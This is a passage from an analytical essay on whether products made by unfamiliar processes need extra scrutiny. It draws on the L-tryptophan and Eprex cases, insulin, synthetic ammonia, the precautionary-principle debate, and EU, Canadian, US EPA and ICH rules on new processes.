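The figure also depends on how someone chose the process. Suppose one untried process in twenty has a hidden fault, and that faulty processes are always cheaper than sound ones. A person who picks at random gets a faulty one 5% of the time. An optimiser that picks the cheapest of twenty gets a faulty one about 64% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the twenty is faulty. If its choice passes the inspection that catches 90% of faults, there is still a 15% chance that the process is faulty. The true chance may be higher, since an optimiser that can predict the inspection has a reason to prefer faults the inspection will miss.

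It is also hard to know what share of faults an inspection catches. One way to test this is to plant faults and count how many it finds, but it would have to find roughly 1,100 in a row to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.27% of them. The test would also cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant, and the worry about unfamiliar means is mostly about other kinds.

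The customary process may also be less well tested than it seems. Ten thousand burritos made from one batch of flour are closer to a single trial than to 10,000 independent ones. If the people who ate them were watched for only a week, the record doesn't cover effects that take a year to appear.

Finally, the example compares the chance that one lunch does harm with the chance that a whole process is faulty. If a faulty process hurts only one diner in fifty, a 1.1% chance of a fault comes to about a 0.02% chance of harm per lunch, slightly below the bound for the customary process. By that measure, the inspection that catches 90% of faults is already good enough. But the new process concentrates the harm in one unlikely case. Over a million lunches, the customary process at its upper bound would harm about 300 people, while the new process would most likely harm nobody but would have a 1.1%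 chance of harming 20,000. The average for the new process is about 220, so anyone who looks only at averages should choose it. Someone who fears 20,000 injuries at once more than 300 scattered ones may reasonably refuse it, or at least refuse to serve a million lunches before anyone has watched the first thousand diners.

### Contaminated L-tryptophan

L-tryptophan is an amino acid found in ordinary protein. In the 1980s many Americans took it as a supplement, often for poor sleep or depression. In late 1989 doctors in New Mexico linked it to an illness they had not seen before, eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, which causes disabling muscle pain and a very high count of one type of white blood cell. According to *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990), 97% of patients had taken tryptophan before they fell ill, and 27% had nerve damage or inflammation, which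 in some cases led to paralysis and death. Auerbach and Falk (1991), in *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, counted 1,541 reported cases and 28 deaths by December 1990, and thought the true number of cases was probably several times higher. *Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* (1993) gives a later figure of 36 deaths.

The patients had bought what looked like a familiar product. To find out where it came from, Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues (1990), in *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome*, compared patients in Minnesota with people who had taken tryptophan without falling ill. Among those whose tryptophan they could trace, 29 of 30 patients had used a single manufacturer's product, compared with 21 of 35 of the others. The odds of having used that manufacturer were about 19 times as high for patients, but because the sample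 was small, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2.5 to 845.

The manufacturer, Showa Denko of Japan, grew bacteria that produced the amino acid and then purified it. Belongia and colleagues linked the patients' lots to two changes in this process. The company had cut the amount of powdered carbon in one purification step (odds ratio 9.0, interval 1.1 to 84.6) and introduced a new strain of the bacterium (odds ratio 6.0, interval 0.8 to 51.8). The link with the strain is weaker, since its interval includes 1, which would mean no association. But the company had tended to make the two changes together (correlation 0.78), so comparing lots could not establish which one was to blame. Perhaps the new strain produced something that the usual amount of carbon would have removed.

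Chemical analysis did find a suspect compound, labeled peak E, in 9 of 12 retail lots that patients had used and in 3 of 11 that the comparison group had used. Rejecting every lot with peak E would have stopped three-quarters of the patients' lots and about a quarter of the others. However, nobody would have known to test for it beforehand. In 1990 the CDC, the US public health agency, estimated that the compound made up only about 0.01% of a typical lot linked to the disease, so a lot could have been 99.9% pure and still have contained ten times that much.

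Further analysis did not settle the cause. *Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* reports more than 60 minor contaminants in the company's tryptophan, six of them associated with the disease. Twenty-eight years after the outbreak, *Structure determination of disease associated peak AAA from L-Tryptophan* (Klarskov, Gagnon and colleagues, 2017) identified the last of the six as two closely related molecules, but it was still not known whether they had any part in causing the disease.

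The case directly supports the precautionary argument. For months, the manufacturer's name and the lot number were a better guide to danger than anything a chemist could say about the powder. Someone who holds the outcome-only view can reply that the contaminant was in the tablets all along, so the end state was never the familiar one. That is correct, so the disagreement is about what inspection can reveal. The description "L-tryptophan tablets" omitted the contaminant, and people who knew the manufacturing process had changed had a reason to doubt that description, which customers lacked.

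Auerbach and Falk note that some cases linked to tryptophan came before both the epidemic and the changes in manufacturing. They suggest that the contaminant may also arise, less often or in smaller amounts, under other conditions. If so, the customary process had a worse record than anyone thought, because nobody had been counting cases. How strongly a clean record supports a process's safety therefore depends on how carefully people looked for harm.

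The other complication is that a rule against unfamiliar means would probably have caught Showa Denko's new strain of bacteria, which was genetically engineered, but not the reduction in ordinary carbon powder. If that reduction was responsible, an overseer watching for exotic technology would have approved the fatal change. The company's record applied only to the particular process it had been using, and an ordinary change can invalidate such a record as thoroughly as an exotic one. Yet manufacturers change their processes constantly, and if they discarded the whole record each time, none of them would have one. Drug regulators deal with this by asking whether a changed process still yields a comparable product.

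Inspection improved afterwards. *Safety of l‐tryptophan produced using Escherichia coli CGMCC 11674*, an assessment by a European Food Safety Authority panel, cites a European Pharmacopoeia limit of 10 milligrams per kilogram for the peak E compound, about a tenth of its concentration in a typical lot from the outbreak. The panel had earlier been unable to conclude that one product was safe when its samples contained 16 to 18 milligrams per kilogram, and the applicant changed its manufacturing process. Testing against the limit would detect a repeat of 1989 if peak E was the cause or reliably accompanied it, but would not detect a contaminant that a future process introduces for the first time.

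### Reformulated epoetin

Epoetin is a manufactured version of erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Doctors give it to people with anaemia, particularly from kidney disease. A few patients develop antibodies to epoetin that also neutralise their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow then almost stops producing red cells, a condition called pure red-cell aplasia, and they come to depend on transfusions.

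The review *Erythropoietin* reports that people worried early on about antibodies to manufactured erythropoietin, because patients sometimes developed antibodies to manufactured insulin. But manufactured erythropoietin is nearly identical to the natural hormone, and doctors treated hundreds of thousands of patients for years without any sign of antibodies. HealthDay's *Watchful Eye on Drug Side Effects Pays Off* reports that the trials before approval showed no evidence of the condition in patients taking Eprex, a brand of epoetin sold in Europe and Canada.

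In 1998 the manufacturer of Eprex removed albumin, a protein from human blood, from the formulation because people feared that it could transmit a form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder (Northwestern University, *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia*, 2004). It replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a detergent-like stabiliser, and the amino acid glycine. Cases of pure red-cell aplasia then began to appear. *Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin* (2002) describes 13 patients found within three years.

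Bennett, Luminari and colleagues, in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, later collected 191 cases from around the world, of which 175 involved Eprex. Their estimates for 2001 to 2003, per 100,000 patients treated for a year, were:

| Product | Cases per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Eprex without albumin | 18 |
| Eprex with albumin | 6 |
| Neorecormon | 1 |
| Epogen | 0.2 |

*Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* cites other estimates for Eprex in kidney patients, ranging from 2 to 45 per 100,000.

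Researchers still dispute the mechanism. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* sets out two explanations. In one, polysorbate 80 drew compounds out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in the syringes, and these compounds provoked the immune system into attacking the drug. In the other, the drug was less stable without albumin if it got too warm. Doctors in some countries had also been injecting the new version under the skin, while countries without any cases gave it into a vein, according to Northwestern University. The rate fell by 83% after hospitals stored and handled the drug more carefully and went back to injecting it into kidney patients' veins, but they made these changes at about the same time, so the fall does not help to separate the causes. MacDougall, Casadevall and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of erythropoietin antibody-mediated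 pure red cell aplasia*, report that the European Union ruled out injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients from 2002 to 2006.

Stabilisers and rubber stoppers are ordinary technologies, and describing the outcome as "anaemia treated with epoetin" would leave both out. Inspecting the liquid more closely might have revealed compounds from the stopper, if they were the cause. It would not have revealed that patients would make antibodies to the drug, because that part of the outcome developed over time in the patients.

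The rates also show a weakness in the numerical example, which counted a yearly risk of 0.03% as a good record. Eighteen cases per 100,000 patient-years is a yearly risk of only 0.018%. With a true rate of 18, a study of 10,000 patient-years would find no cases about one time in six. Researchers would need about 300,000 patient-years without a case to bring the upper bound down to the rate for Neorecormon. Doctors caught the problem much sooner because the condition is otherwise so rare that 13 patients stood out. If the new formulation had caused the same number of extra heart attacks, they might never have noticed. A good record is therefore strong evidence against harms that are common or strange, but weak evidence against a small increase in an ordinary one.

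### Insulin and ammonia

Tryptophan and epoetin are well known because they went wrong, and a list of famous accidents will make any new process look dangerous. Recombinant human insulin is a useful comparison. People with diabetes long relied on insulin from pig and cattle pancreases. Since the early 1980s, manufacturers have also made human insulin in microbes that carry the human gene, a stranger change than using less carbon powder. *Erythropoietin* reports that this change greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the antibodies that made some patients resistant to treatment.

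The customary means therefore had a side effect that the unfamiliar means made less common. The precautionary argument allows for this, since it is about what people know, not which process is better. But this example counts against treating a long record as a good one, because doctors had learned a great deal about animal insulin, including that it caused problems.

Insulin is an imperfect test of the means alone, because the old and new products were different molecules. It does show that a broad label such as "made by genetic engineering" is little help, since genetically engineered microbes made both human insulin and the tryptophan of 1989. Assessors can also inspect insulin more completely, because it is one molecule that patients take in measured doses, and doctors can soon see whether it controls their blood sugar. An assessor in 1980 would still have needed trials to find out how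 patients' immune systems reacted.

The harm from synthetic ammonia came instead from the quantity used. The Haber–Bosch process, in industrial use since 1913, makes ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high pressure. The product is the same molecule that manure gives off, and a farmer who tested a sack of fertiliser made from it would have found nothing alarming. Once fertiliser was cheap, farmers spread so much that nitrogen washed into rivers and coastal waters, where it feeds algae whose decay uses up the oxygen that fish need. Soil microbes also turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas.

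Neither a perfect inspection of the sack nor 10,000 harmless uses would have given warning of this. The farmers' runoff collected in the same rivers, so the ten-thousandth farmer's did more damage than the first's. The new means mattered because they removed a limit on quantity that nobody had thought of as a safeguard. The unfamiliar chemistry was not the problem, since enough manure would have had much the same effect. An assessor who asked only whether the product was the same would have missed the danger, but one who asked what people would do with much more of it might have noticed. Someone with the outcome-only view can ask that question just as well, provided they treat the river basin, not the sack, as the end state to inspect.

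### Precaution against ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that precaution should override everything else only when an action is suspected of risking *ruin*, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as the extinction of humanity. In those cases, they would require those who propose the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For harm that stays local, they recommend the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

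Their case rests partly on repetition. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once may look reasonable, and so may taking it again. But the chance of ruin is about 63% after 10,000 repetitions and about 95% after 30,000. A record of 10,000 harmless uses would be excellent for lunches, but it is not reassuring here, because the upper bound it gives is 0.03% per use, and a risk that high would mean a 95% chance of ruin over the next 10,000 uses. The record would also look clean whatever the risk, because nobody would survive ruin to consult it.

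They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because it extends over all future time. Any nonzero chance of ruin multiplied by an infinite loss is still infinite, so no finite benefit can compensate for it. Doubt about a scientific model is therefore a reason for more caution, because it widens the range of possible results to include more disastrous ones.

The argument from repetition is the better of the two. It assumes that the risk stays the same each time, but people can reduce it by learning from experience. If the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000 at first and halves with every repetition, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. But that depends on being able to learn without a disaster, which is hardest when the first failure would cause ruin. The argument from infinite cost would rule out almost any action, since almost any action has some conceivable path to catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues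 answer that some risks are practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That is reassuring about things that resemble those variations. For anything else, someone still has to judge which tiny chances to take seriously, although the argument from infinite cost was meant to make that judgment unnecessary.

By Taleb and colleagues' test, neither the tryptophan outbreak nor the epoetin cases called for the precautionary principle, because both were serious but could be stopped. The US Food and Drug Administration recalled tryptophan in November 1989, and Auerbach and Falk knew of only eight cases that began after January 1990. Insulin production also seems to fall outside the principle, because the engineered microbes it uses stay in closed vessels. Ammonia comes closest to meeting the test, since its effects are global and grow faster than the quantity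 released. Taleb and colleagues expect harm to grow this way in anything fragile, just as one large stone injures a person more than the same weight of pebbles. They recommend spreading our effects on the planet over many unrelated pollutants, partly because a substance that looks safe in small doses may not be safe in large ones. But nitrogen pollution has not been ruinous so far, and the ammonia industry's small initial output would not have met their test.

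They apply their own argument to genetically modified crops, which they would severely restrict. Such crops can breed with wild plants, and farmers plant them over huge areas. Traditional breeding changes plants too, but slowly and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads. They think small amounts of nuclear power need only careful risk management, because accidents are local and well studied. These verdicts depend more on how far harm can spread than on how unfamiliar the technology is. They concede that growing a single crop worldwide is a concern even without genetic engineering, but they think genetic engineering makes it much worse.

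That makes the test useful to someone judging an unfamiliar process. Taleb and colleagues argue that analysts can often tell whether harm would spread without knowing what the harm would be, by studying how the system's parts are connected. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with nanomachinery, but an engineer may be able to show that a machine cannot copy itself and stops working outside the kitchen. That would remove the main way a local failure could become a global disaster. If the machine can copy itself, a record of 10,000 good burritos does not rule out such a disaster.

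### The risk of refusing

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. It would regulate an activity even when nobody can show that the activity is likely to do significant harm. But in the cases that matter, every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle, applied consistently, forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. In *The Paralyzing Principle* he considers the defence that precaution is a kind of insurance and may draw attention to neglected problems. He grants that it may do some good in this way, but thinks the defence still fails because there are risks on every side.

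The epoetin case fits his objection closely, because the manufacturer changed Eprex as a precaution. It removed albumin, which people worried might carry a fatal disease, and the replacement formulation came with a different harm. This doesn't prove that the change was a mistake, since the chance that albumin would transmit the disease was uncertain and the consequences would have been dreadful. Advice to "take precautions" could not have settled whether to keep the albumin or replace it, because there was a precautionary case for each. Preferring the customary formulation would have avoided the new harm but left the risk of disease, which people had good reason to fear.

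With insulin, refusing the new means would have left more patients with antibodies to the animal product. With ammonia, refusal would have done far more harm, because billions of people now eat food grown with synthetic fertiliser. An assessor in 1913 who foresaw only the dead zones would have given very bad advice. The objection is weakest for tryptophan. If Showa Denko had kept its old strain and its usual amount of carbon, customers might have paid a little more for the supplement, and the company might have sold less of it. Those losses are small compared with 36 deaths, so a modest chance of harm would have justified refusing the changes until somebody had tested them.

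Taleb and colleagues partly answer the objection by limiting their principle to risks of ruin and leaving everything else to cost-benefit analysis. If a new process could destroy the food supply and the old one merely costs more, refusing the new one is not paralysing. The objection still applies when either choice could lead to ruin. Suppose an untested technology has a small chance of causing a global catastrophe but is also the best hope of preventing a different one. If both losses are infinite, multiplying them by their probabilities no longer ranks the options, and the only way to choose is by which catastrophe is more likely.

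For smaller harms, Sunstein's point means that the estimate should be compared with the harms of the customary process. In the numerical example, the new process had to match a customary one with no known harms. Suppose instead that the customary process injures 2% of the people who use it. A new process with a 1.1% chance of a fault would then be safer on average, even if the fault injured everyone. While people wait for the new process to be inspected, they give up a 98.9% chance that nobody is injured.

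## How food, chemical and drug rules treat new processes

Regulators often have to decide whether to review a familiar product that a company makes in a new way. A *process-triggered rule* requires a review because of how the product was made, and a *product-triggered rule* requires one because of what the finished product is like. A restaurant that served burritos assembled by nanomachinery would need approval under a process-triggered rule even if the burritos matched ordinary ones in every respect. Under a product-triggered rule, it would need approval only if they differed from ordinary burritos in a way the rule covered.

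Both kinds of rule decide only which products get a review. A plant can need a review and pass it easily, and selling poisonous food is illegal even if the food needs no review. Regulators can't examine everything, so the rules rely on a rough guess about which products are most likely to have hidden side effects.

### Gene-edited plants before 2026

EU law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) was originally based on the process used to make them. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to sell one needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and must then label, trace and monitor it.

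The directive exempts some older techniques, including certain kinds of mutagenesis, which changes a plant's genome without inserting foreign DNA. In traditional mutagenesis, breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations, then keep the few plants that turn out well. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR change DNA at a place the breeder chooses, and it was unclear whether the exemption covered them.

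Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations took the question to court. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) summarises the ruling in case C-528/16. The judges held that plants made by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only techniques that people have conventionally used in a number of applications and have a long safety record. Techniques that emerged after the directive do not qualify. The judges reasoned that directly changing a genome can have the same effects as inserting a foreign gene, and that the new techniques produce modified varieties much faster than the old ones, so exempting them would have gone against the precautionary principle.

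EU Law Analysis (2018) reports that some scientists called the ruling "catastrophic" and others "absurd". The plant scientist Stefan Jansson photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling, and pointed out that the same plant had become a GMO overnight. Green members of the European Parliament welcomed the ruling in *A victory for food safety and the environment* (Greens/EFA, 2018).

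The judges held that nobody had enough experience with the technique that made the cabbage. They never claimed that the cabbage itself had changed, so Jansson's photographs don't refute them. The weaker part of their position is the exemption for random mutagenesis, which alters many genes at once without anyone choosing them. Its safety record covers the whole procedure of making mutants and discarding the bad ones. Breeders who edit genes also discard the bad ones, so at least part of that record should apply to their plants.

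The argument about speed is stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new variety in 10,000 is harmful whichever technique produced it. Breeders who release ten varieties a year would release a harmful one about once in a thousand years, while breeders who release a thousand a year would do so about once a decade. A technique that sped up releases this much would increase total harm without making any single variety riskier, much as cheap ammonia did.

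### The 2026 criteria for category 1

The European Parliament approved a new law for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Jansson's cabbage still counts as a GMO until then.

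The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. *Targeted mutagenesis* changes DNA at chosen places, and *cisgenesis* inserts DNA from the breeders' gene pool, which is all the genetic information in the species and in any species that breeders can cross with it. The finished plant may not contain DNA from outside that pool. The regulation places plants in category 1 if they are equivalent to conventional ones, and exempts them from GMO law. For targeted mutagenesis, the conditions are:

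- Each change replaces or inserts no more than 20 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, or deletes any number of them.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three of these changes. Changes in introns and regulatory sequences do not count towards this limit.

For cisgenesis, they are:

- Each change inserts a continuous sequence from the gene pool, replaces some of the plant's own DNA with such a sequence, or inverts or moves a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA.
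- The changes produce a combination of sequences that already occurs in the gene pool, or they leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted, or both.

A plant may have no more than 20 of these changes in total per monoploid genome (one complete set of chromosomes). A plant with two sets can have up to 40, and bread wheat, which has six, can have up to 120. The breeder also must not have intended the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

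A breeder can delete 5,000 nucleotides to disable a gene, or insert a whole gene from a wild relative where it interrupts no other gene, and the plant can still qualify for category 1. It doesn't qualify if the breeder inserts 21 nucleotides of their own design, or makes a fourth small change to the same protein-coding sequence, unless that fourth change is in an intron.

The breeder mainly uses DNA sequence data and information about the techniques to prove that the conditions are met. A national authority or the European Food Safety Authority then has 30 working days to check this. The breeder does not need to run field trials first, because the conditions do not depend on trial results.

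The legislators had a practical reason for the change as well as a scientific one. European GMO laboratories had reported that no analytical method can distinguish a gene-edited product from an ordinarily bred one with identical DNA. A rule that covers such plants because of how they were made can be enforced only through paperwork, and an importer with false papers could evade it. EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026) describes the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of the process used to make them.

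Jessica Polfjärd, who steered the law through Parliament, told WAM (2026) that it would give farmers safe, science-based tools and crops that need fewer pesticides. The farm organisations Copa and Cogeca called it a landmark, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on 'more innovative plant breeding'* (2026) reports that consumer groups had concerns.

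The criteria's main weakness is that they test whether nature or a conventional breeder could have made changes of this kind, even though these particular changes may never have occurred before. Forty small edits may each resemble a natural mutation, but breeders might never have found the combination by crossing plants. The regulation still applies conventional breeding's record to that plant, which has no record of its own.

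A plant can be equivalent to a conventional one and still be unsafe. In the 1960s American breeders released the Lenape potato, a product of ordinary crossing, and growers had to give it up because it contained high levels of a natural toxin. The regulation's defenders can accept this, because they claim only that a category 1 plant is about as risky as a conventional one. If they are right, there is no safety reason to check one and not the other. Someone who thinks conventional plants get too few checks will want more checks on both.

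### Where EU law still counts the means

The process still matters under the European Parliament and Council's rules. Seed from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will include a summary of the techniques used. Organic farmers may not use these plants. But food made from them needs no GMO label, so shoppers who want to avoid them will mostly have to buy organic.

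The stated reasons for these provisions are to protect consumer trust and to let producers who want to avoid the techniques do so. The provisions make little sense as safety measures, because the same law treats the risks of category 1 plants as comparable to those of conventional ones and lets organic produce contain traces of them when farmers can't reasonably keep them out. The ban in organic farming will last until legislators have considered further whether the techniques fit organic principles. The regulation therefore treats the safety objection to unfamiliar means as answered for category 1, while still accommodating people who care how breeders made a plant.

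All other plants made with the two techniques fall into category 2 and stay under GMO law, which requires authorisation, labelling and tracing. A track record can still reduce the evidence needed for authorisation, because assessors consider people's experience of eating and growing the same species, or plants with similar traits or DNA. The authorities may also waive the requirement for environmental monitoring after the plant goes on sale.

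Familiarity also limits what the whole law covers. The law leaves out animals, fungi and microorganisms because scientists know less about editing them. It also leaves out plants with genes from species that breeders could not cross with them. A gene-edited bacterium gets no easier treatment even if its changes are as small as those in a category 1 plant.

Herbicide-tolerant plants are excluded from category 1 because of their trait. Farmers may spray such crops so heavily that weeds become resistant, and the legislators acknowledge that this can happen whichever breeding technique produced the crop. But tolerance triggers the full review only when the plant was made with the new techniques, and a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance falls outside GMO law. Anyone who holds the outcome-only view should find this difference hard to defend, since the way a crop was bred doesn't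 change how weeds respond to the herbicide.

### Canada's plants with novel traits

Under the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 2000-07*, a plant has novel traits if someone has deliberately introduced a trait that is new to the species and could affect the plant's use and safety for people or the environment. This definition applies whether the breeder used biotechnology, mutagenesis or ordinary crossing. Inf'OGM notes that Canada therefore has no separate rules for GMOs.

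The Canadian Food Inspection Agency has assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, over 25 of them produced by conventional breeding (CFIA 2023). Companies that get approval for such a plant must have a plan for slowing the spread of resistant weeds, and the agency monitors that risk however the plant was bred.

In 2023 the agency confirmed that it would judge gene-edited plants by their traits. It had concluded that editing causes about as many unintended genetic changes as other breeding methods, or significantly fewer. It also relied on breeders' strict selection. A programme commonly starts with 8,000 to 12,000 plants and ends with two to four promising lines, so a plant with an obvious defect is unlikely to reach a farm. This is good evidence against defects that breeders look for, such as poor growth, but weaker evidence against a subtle effect on wild insects, which would not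 make a breeder reject the plant.

Some triggers in the Canadian system are still close to process triggers. Any plant containing foreign DNA needs authorisation, whatever its traits. The rule is technically product-triggered, since foreign DNA is part of the finished plant, but the DNA is there because of the technique. The agency also limited the 2023 guidance to cultivated species because it has less experience with forest trees and plants meant for natural environments.

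Critics have focused on who decides whether a plant is novel. CFIA's *Directive 94-08* leaves that decision to the developer, and Canada's National Farmers Union objected to this during the consultation on the new guidance. NFU (2021) described the draft as exempting a gene-edited plant without foreign DNA once its developer had determined that the new trait would not have certain effects, such as introducing a toxin that harms other organisms or turning the plant into an invasive weed.

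The developer usually knows the plant better than anyone, but also saves money by deciding that it is not novel. It is easy to reach that conclusion by honest mistake, and without a notification the agency may never learn that there was anything to examine. The EU's procedure for category 1 also relies on the developer's data, but a public body must review the data and publish a decision. This check matters more under a product-triggered rule than a process-triggered one, because deciding whether a trait threatens wild plants takes much more judgement than saying whether CRISPR was used.

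### The mixed test for novel foods

The EU's Novel Food Regulation (2015/2283) combines two kinds of trigger, a new process and a changed product. It covers several groups of food that people in the EU did not eat to any significant degree before 15 May 1997. One group is foods made by a process that nobody used for food production in the EU before that date, but only if the process significantly changes the food's composition or structure in ways that affect its nutritional value, how the body metabolises it, or its level of undesirable substances.

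Suppose a dairy heats milk with a new kind of electrical equipment, and the result has the same nutrients and contaminants as ordinary pasteurised milk. The milk is not a novel food, even though the process is new. Treating the milk with ultraviolet light instead raises its vitamin D content. Because that change matters to the people who drink it, milk treated this way is on the EU's list of authorised novel foods.

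This test also applies to gene-edited plants. The European Parliament and Council say that food from a category 1 plant will count as novel, and need a risk assessment, if its composition or structure has changed significantly in one of these ways. A gene-edited tomato could therefore be conventional under plant law but novel under food law.

The test limits the description of the outcome to features that affect people's health, so trivial differences between two burritos don't count. Under the test, an unfamiliar process is also a reason to examine the product more closely. But the company must know what to measure, and nobody did before the tryptophan outbreak. A change to an old process may not trigger the test, even if it makes the food worse, because this part of the regulation covers only processes that are new to food production.

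The legislators put food that consists of engineered nanomaterials in a separate group with a simpler trigger, so a maker of such food cannot avoid a review by showing that its nutritional value is unchanged.

### Nanoscale chemicals in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose nearly the opposite approach to nanoscale industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA keeps an inventory of chemicals in commercial use, and a company must normally notify the agency at least 90 days before making a chemical that isn't listed. Companies therefore needed to know whether a very finely divided form of a listed chemical counted as new.

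EPA's *TSCA Inventory Status of Nanoscale Substances* (2008) uses *molecular identity* to determine whether a substance is new. Molecular identity means the kinds and numbers of atoms in a substance, the bonds between them and their arrangement in space. Graphite and diamond are different substances because their carbon atoms are arranged differently. Anatase and brookite, two crystal forms of titanium dioxide, are also different substances. But particle size does not affect molecular identity, so nanoscale and coarse anatase count as the same substance. Carbon nanotubes can be new because they may have no ordinary counterpart with the same molecular identity.

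The agency acknowledged that particles of different sizes can have different physical and chemical properties. One reason is that small particles have more surface for their weight, a difference that a description by molecular identity leaves out. Cutting a cube one micrometre wide into cubes ten nanometres wide gives the same mass of material 100 times the surface, and chemical reactions with a solid happen at its surface.

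Environmental groups had objected well before the final paper. EDF (2006) argued that the law's definition of a chemical substance includes more than molecular structure, and noted that the US had issued nearly 4,000 nanotechnology patents since 1985. It seemed odd for companies to tell the patent office that these materials were new and tell the EPA that they were not. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, since an inventor can patent a new use for an old substance.

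When the EPA published its draft in 2007, the former agency official J. Clarence Davies called the agency's practice inadequate. According to analytica-world's *Are nanoscale materials new or existing chemical substances*, he thought that under it the agency would not even be able to tell which substances were nanomaterials. He wanted the agency to use its separate powers over new uses of existing chemicals. His colleague Andrew Maynard objected that the draft ignored research on differences between nanostructures with the same molecular identity.

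Manufacturers defended the approach by arguing that the law defines a substance by its "particular molecular identity", so a change in size cannot create a new one, as Semiconductor Digest's *The EPA's Toxic Substances Control Act* describes. They had a reasonable case about the wording of the statute, and the EPA had never used particle size for this purpose before. But the critics had the better argument about whether size affects safety, which is a separate question from whether Congress wrote a rule that covers size.

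A rule triggered by the product, like the EPA's, fails if its description of the product omits a harmful property. The EPA chose molecular identity partly for convenience, since a company can establish it from chemistry alone, without testing what the particles do in a lung or a river.

On 12 January 2017 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies that make or process certain chemicals in nanoscale form to report once what they know about production volume, exposure, health and safety, and methods of manufacture. Companies do not have to run new safety tests. The substance remains an existing chemical, but the EPA learns how it is made and can use that information to decide whether to investigate.

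### Biological drugs and comparability

People who make biological drugs often say that "the process is the product". Most ordinary drugs are small molecules that chemists can describe completely, such as aspirin, which has 21 atoms. An antibody drug molecule has more than 20,000. Manufacturers grow antibodies in living cells, which attach sugars to them in patterns that depend on conditions such as temperature and nutrients. Each batch is a mixture of slightly different molecules that no set of laboratory tests can fully describe. A company therefore relies partly on the manufacturing process to know what its drug contains.

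If the slogan were literally true, every change of equipment would create a new drug that needed new clinical trials. In 2004 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards, adopted a guideline, Q5E, to deal with changes that a manufacturer makes to its own process.

The manufacturer first compares the product before and after the change. It measures the properties most likely to affect safety and effectiveness, such as the protein's structure and sugars, impurities, and biological activity. It may also expose both versions to heat or other stress, because two products that look the same when fresh can break down differently. The manufacturer has to test more when the change is closer to a step that shapes the molecule.

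What happens next depends on the results and on how much the tests can reveal:

- If the two versions are highly similar and the tests are good enough to detect differences that matter, the manufacturer needs no new animal or human studies.
- If there are small differences, but experience with the drug gives good reason to expect no harm from them, the versions can still count as comparable.
- If the tests might miss an important difference, or the manufacturer can't rule out harm from one it has found, it needs more evidence, which may include studies in animals or people.
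- If the versions are not highly similar, they are not comparable, and the change has in effect produced a different drug.

The guideline therefore allows the two versions to differ if people know enough to predict that the differences will do no harm. They should also consider the dose, the patients and how likely the drug is to provoke an immune reaction, as epoetin did.

A product can also fail the comparison after an ordinary manufacturing change. Genzyme made Myozyme, a treatment for Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, in 160-litre tanks and wanted to move to 2,000-litre ones. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration required a separate application for the drug from the larger tanks. It considered that drug a different product because the sugars on the protein had changed.

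The decision also had a drawback, because patients needed the extra supply that the larger tanks could provide. The slogan can also serve commercial interests, since an established company that insists its confidential process is important makes it harder for competitors to sell a cheaper copy. Q5E partly counters both exaggerations by allowing laboratory evidence to outweigh a change of process, without guaranteeing that it will.

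### How much evidence is enough

Each of these rules lets people ignore how a product was made once they have a certain kind of evidence, and each kind of evidence misses different things.

| Rule | Evidence that the means can be ignored | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, as the Court read it in 2018 | The technique has a long safety record | A harmful plant made by an old technique |
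| EU category 1 | The DNA changes are of kinds and numbers that breeding could produce | Harm from a combination nobody has grown |
| Canada's novel traits | The trait is familiar, or could not affect safety | Effects the developer overlooks |
| EU novel foods | The new process causes no significant change that matters to health | Substances nobody thought to measure |
| EPA inventory | The molecular identity is already listed | Effects of particle size |
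| ICH Q5E | The versions are highly similar, and people can predict that any differences are harmless | Rare reactions that neither tests nor trials detect |

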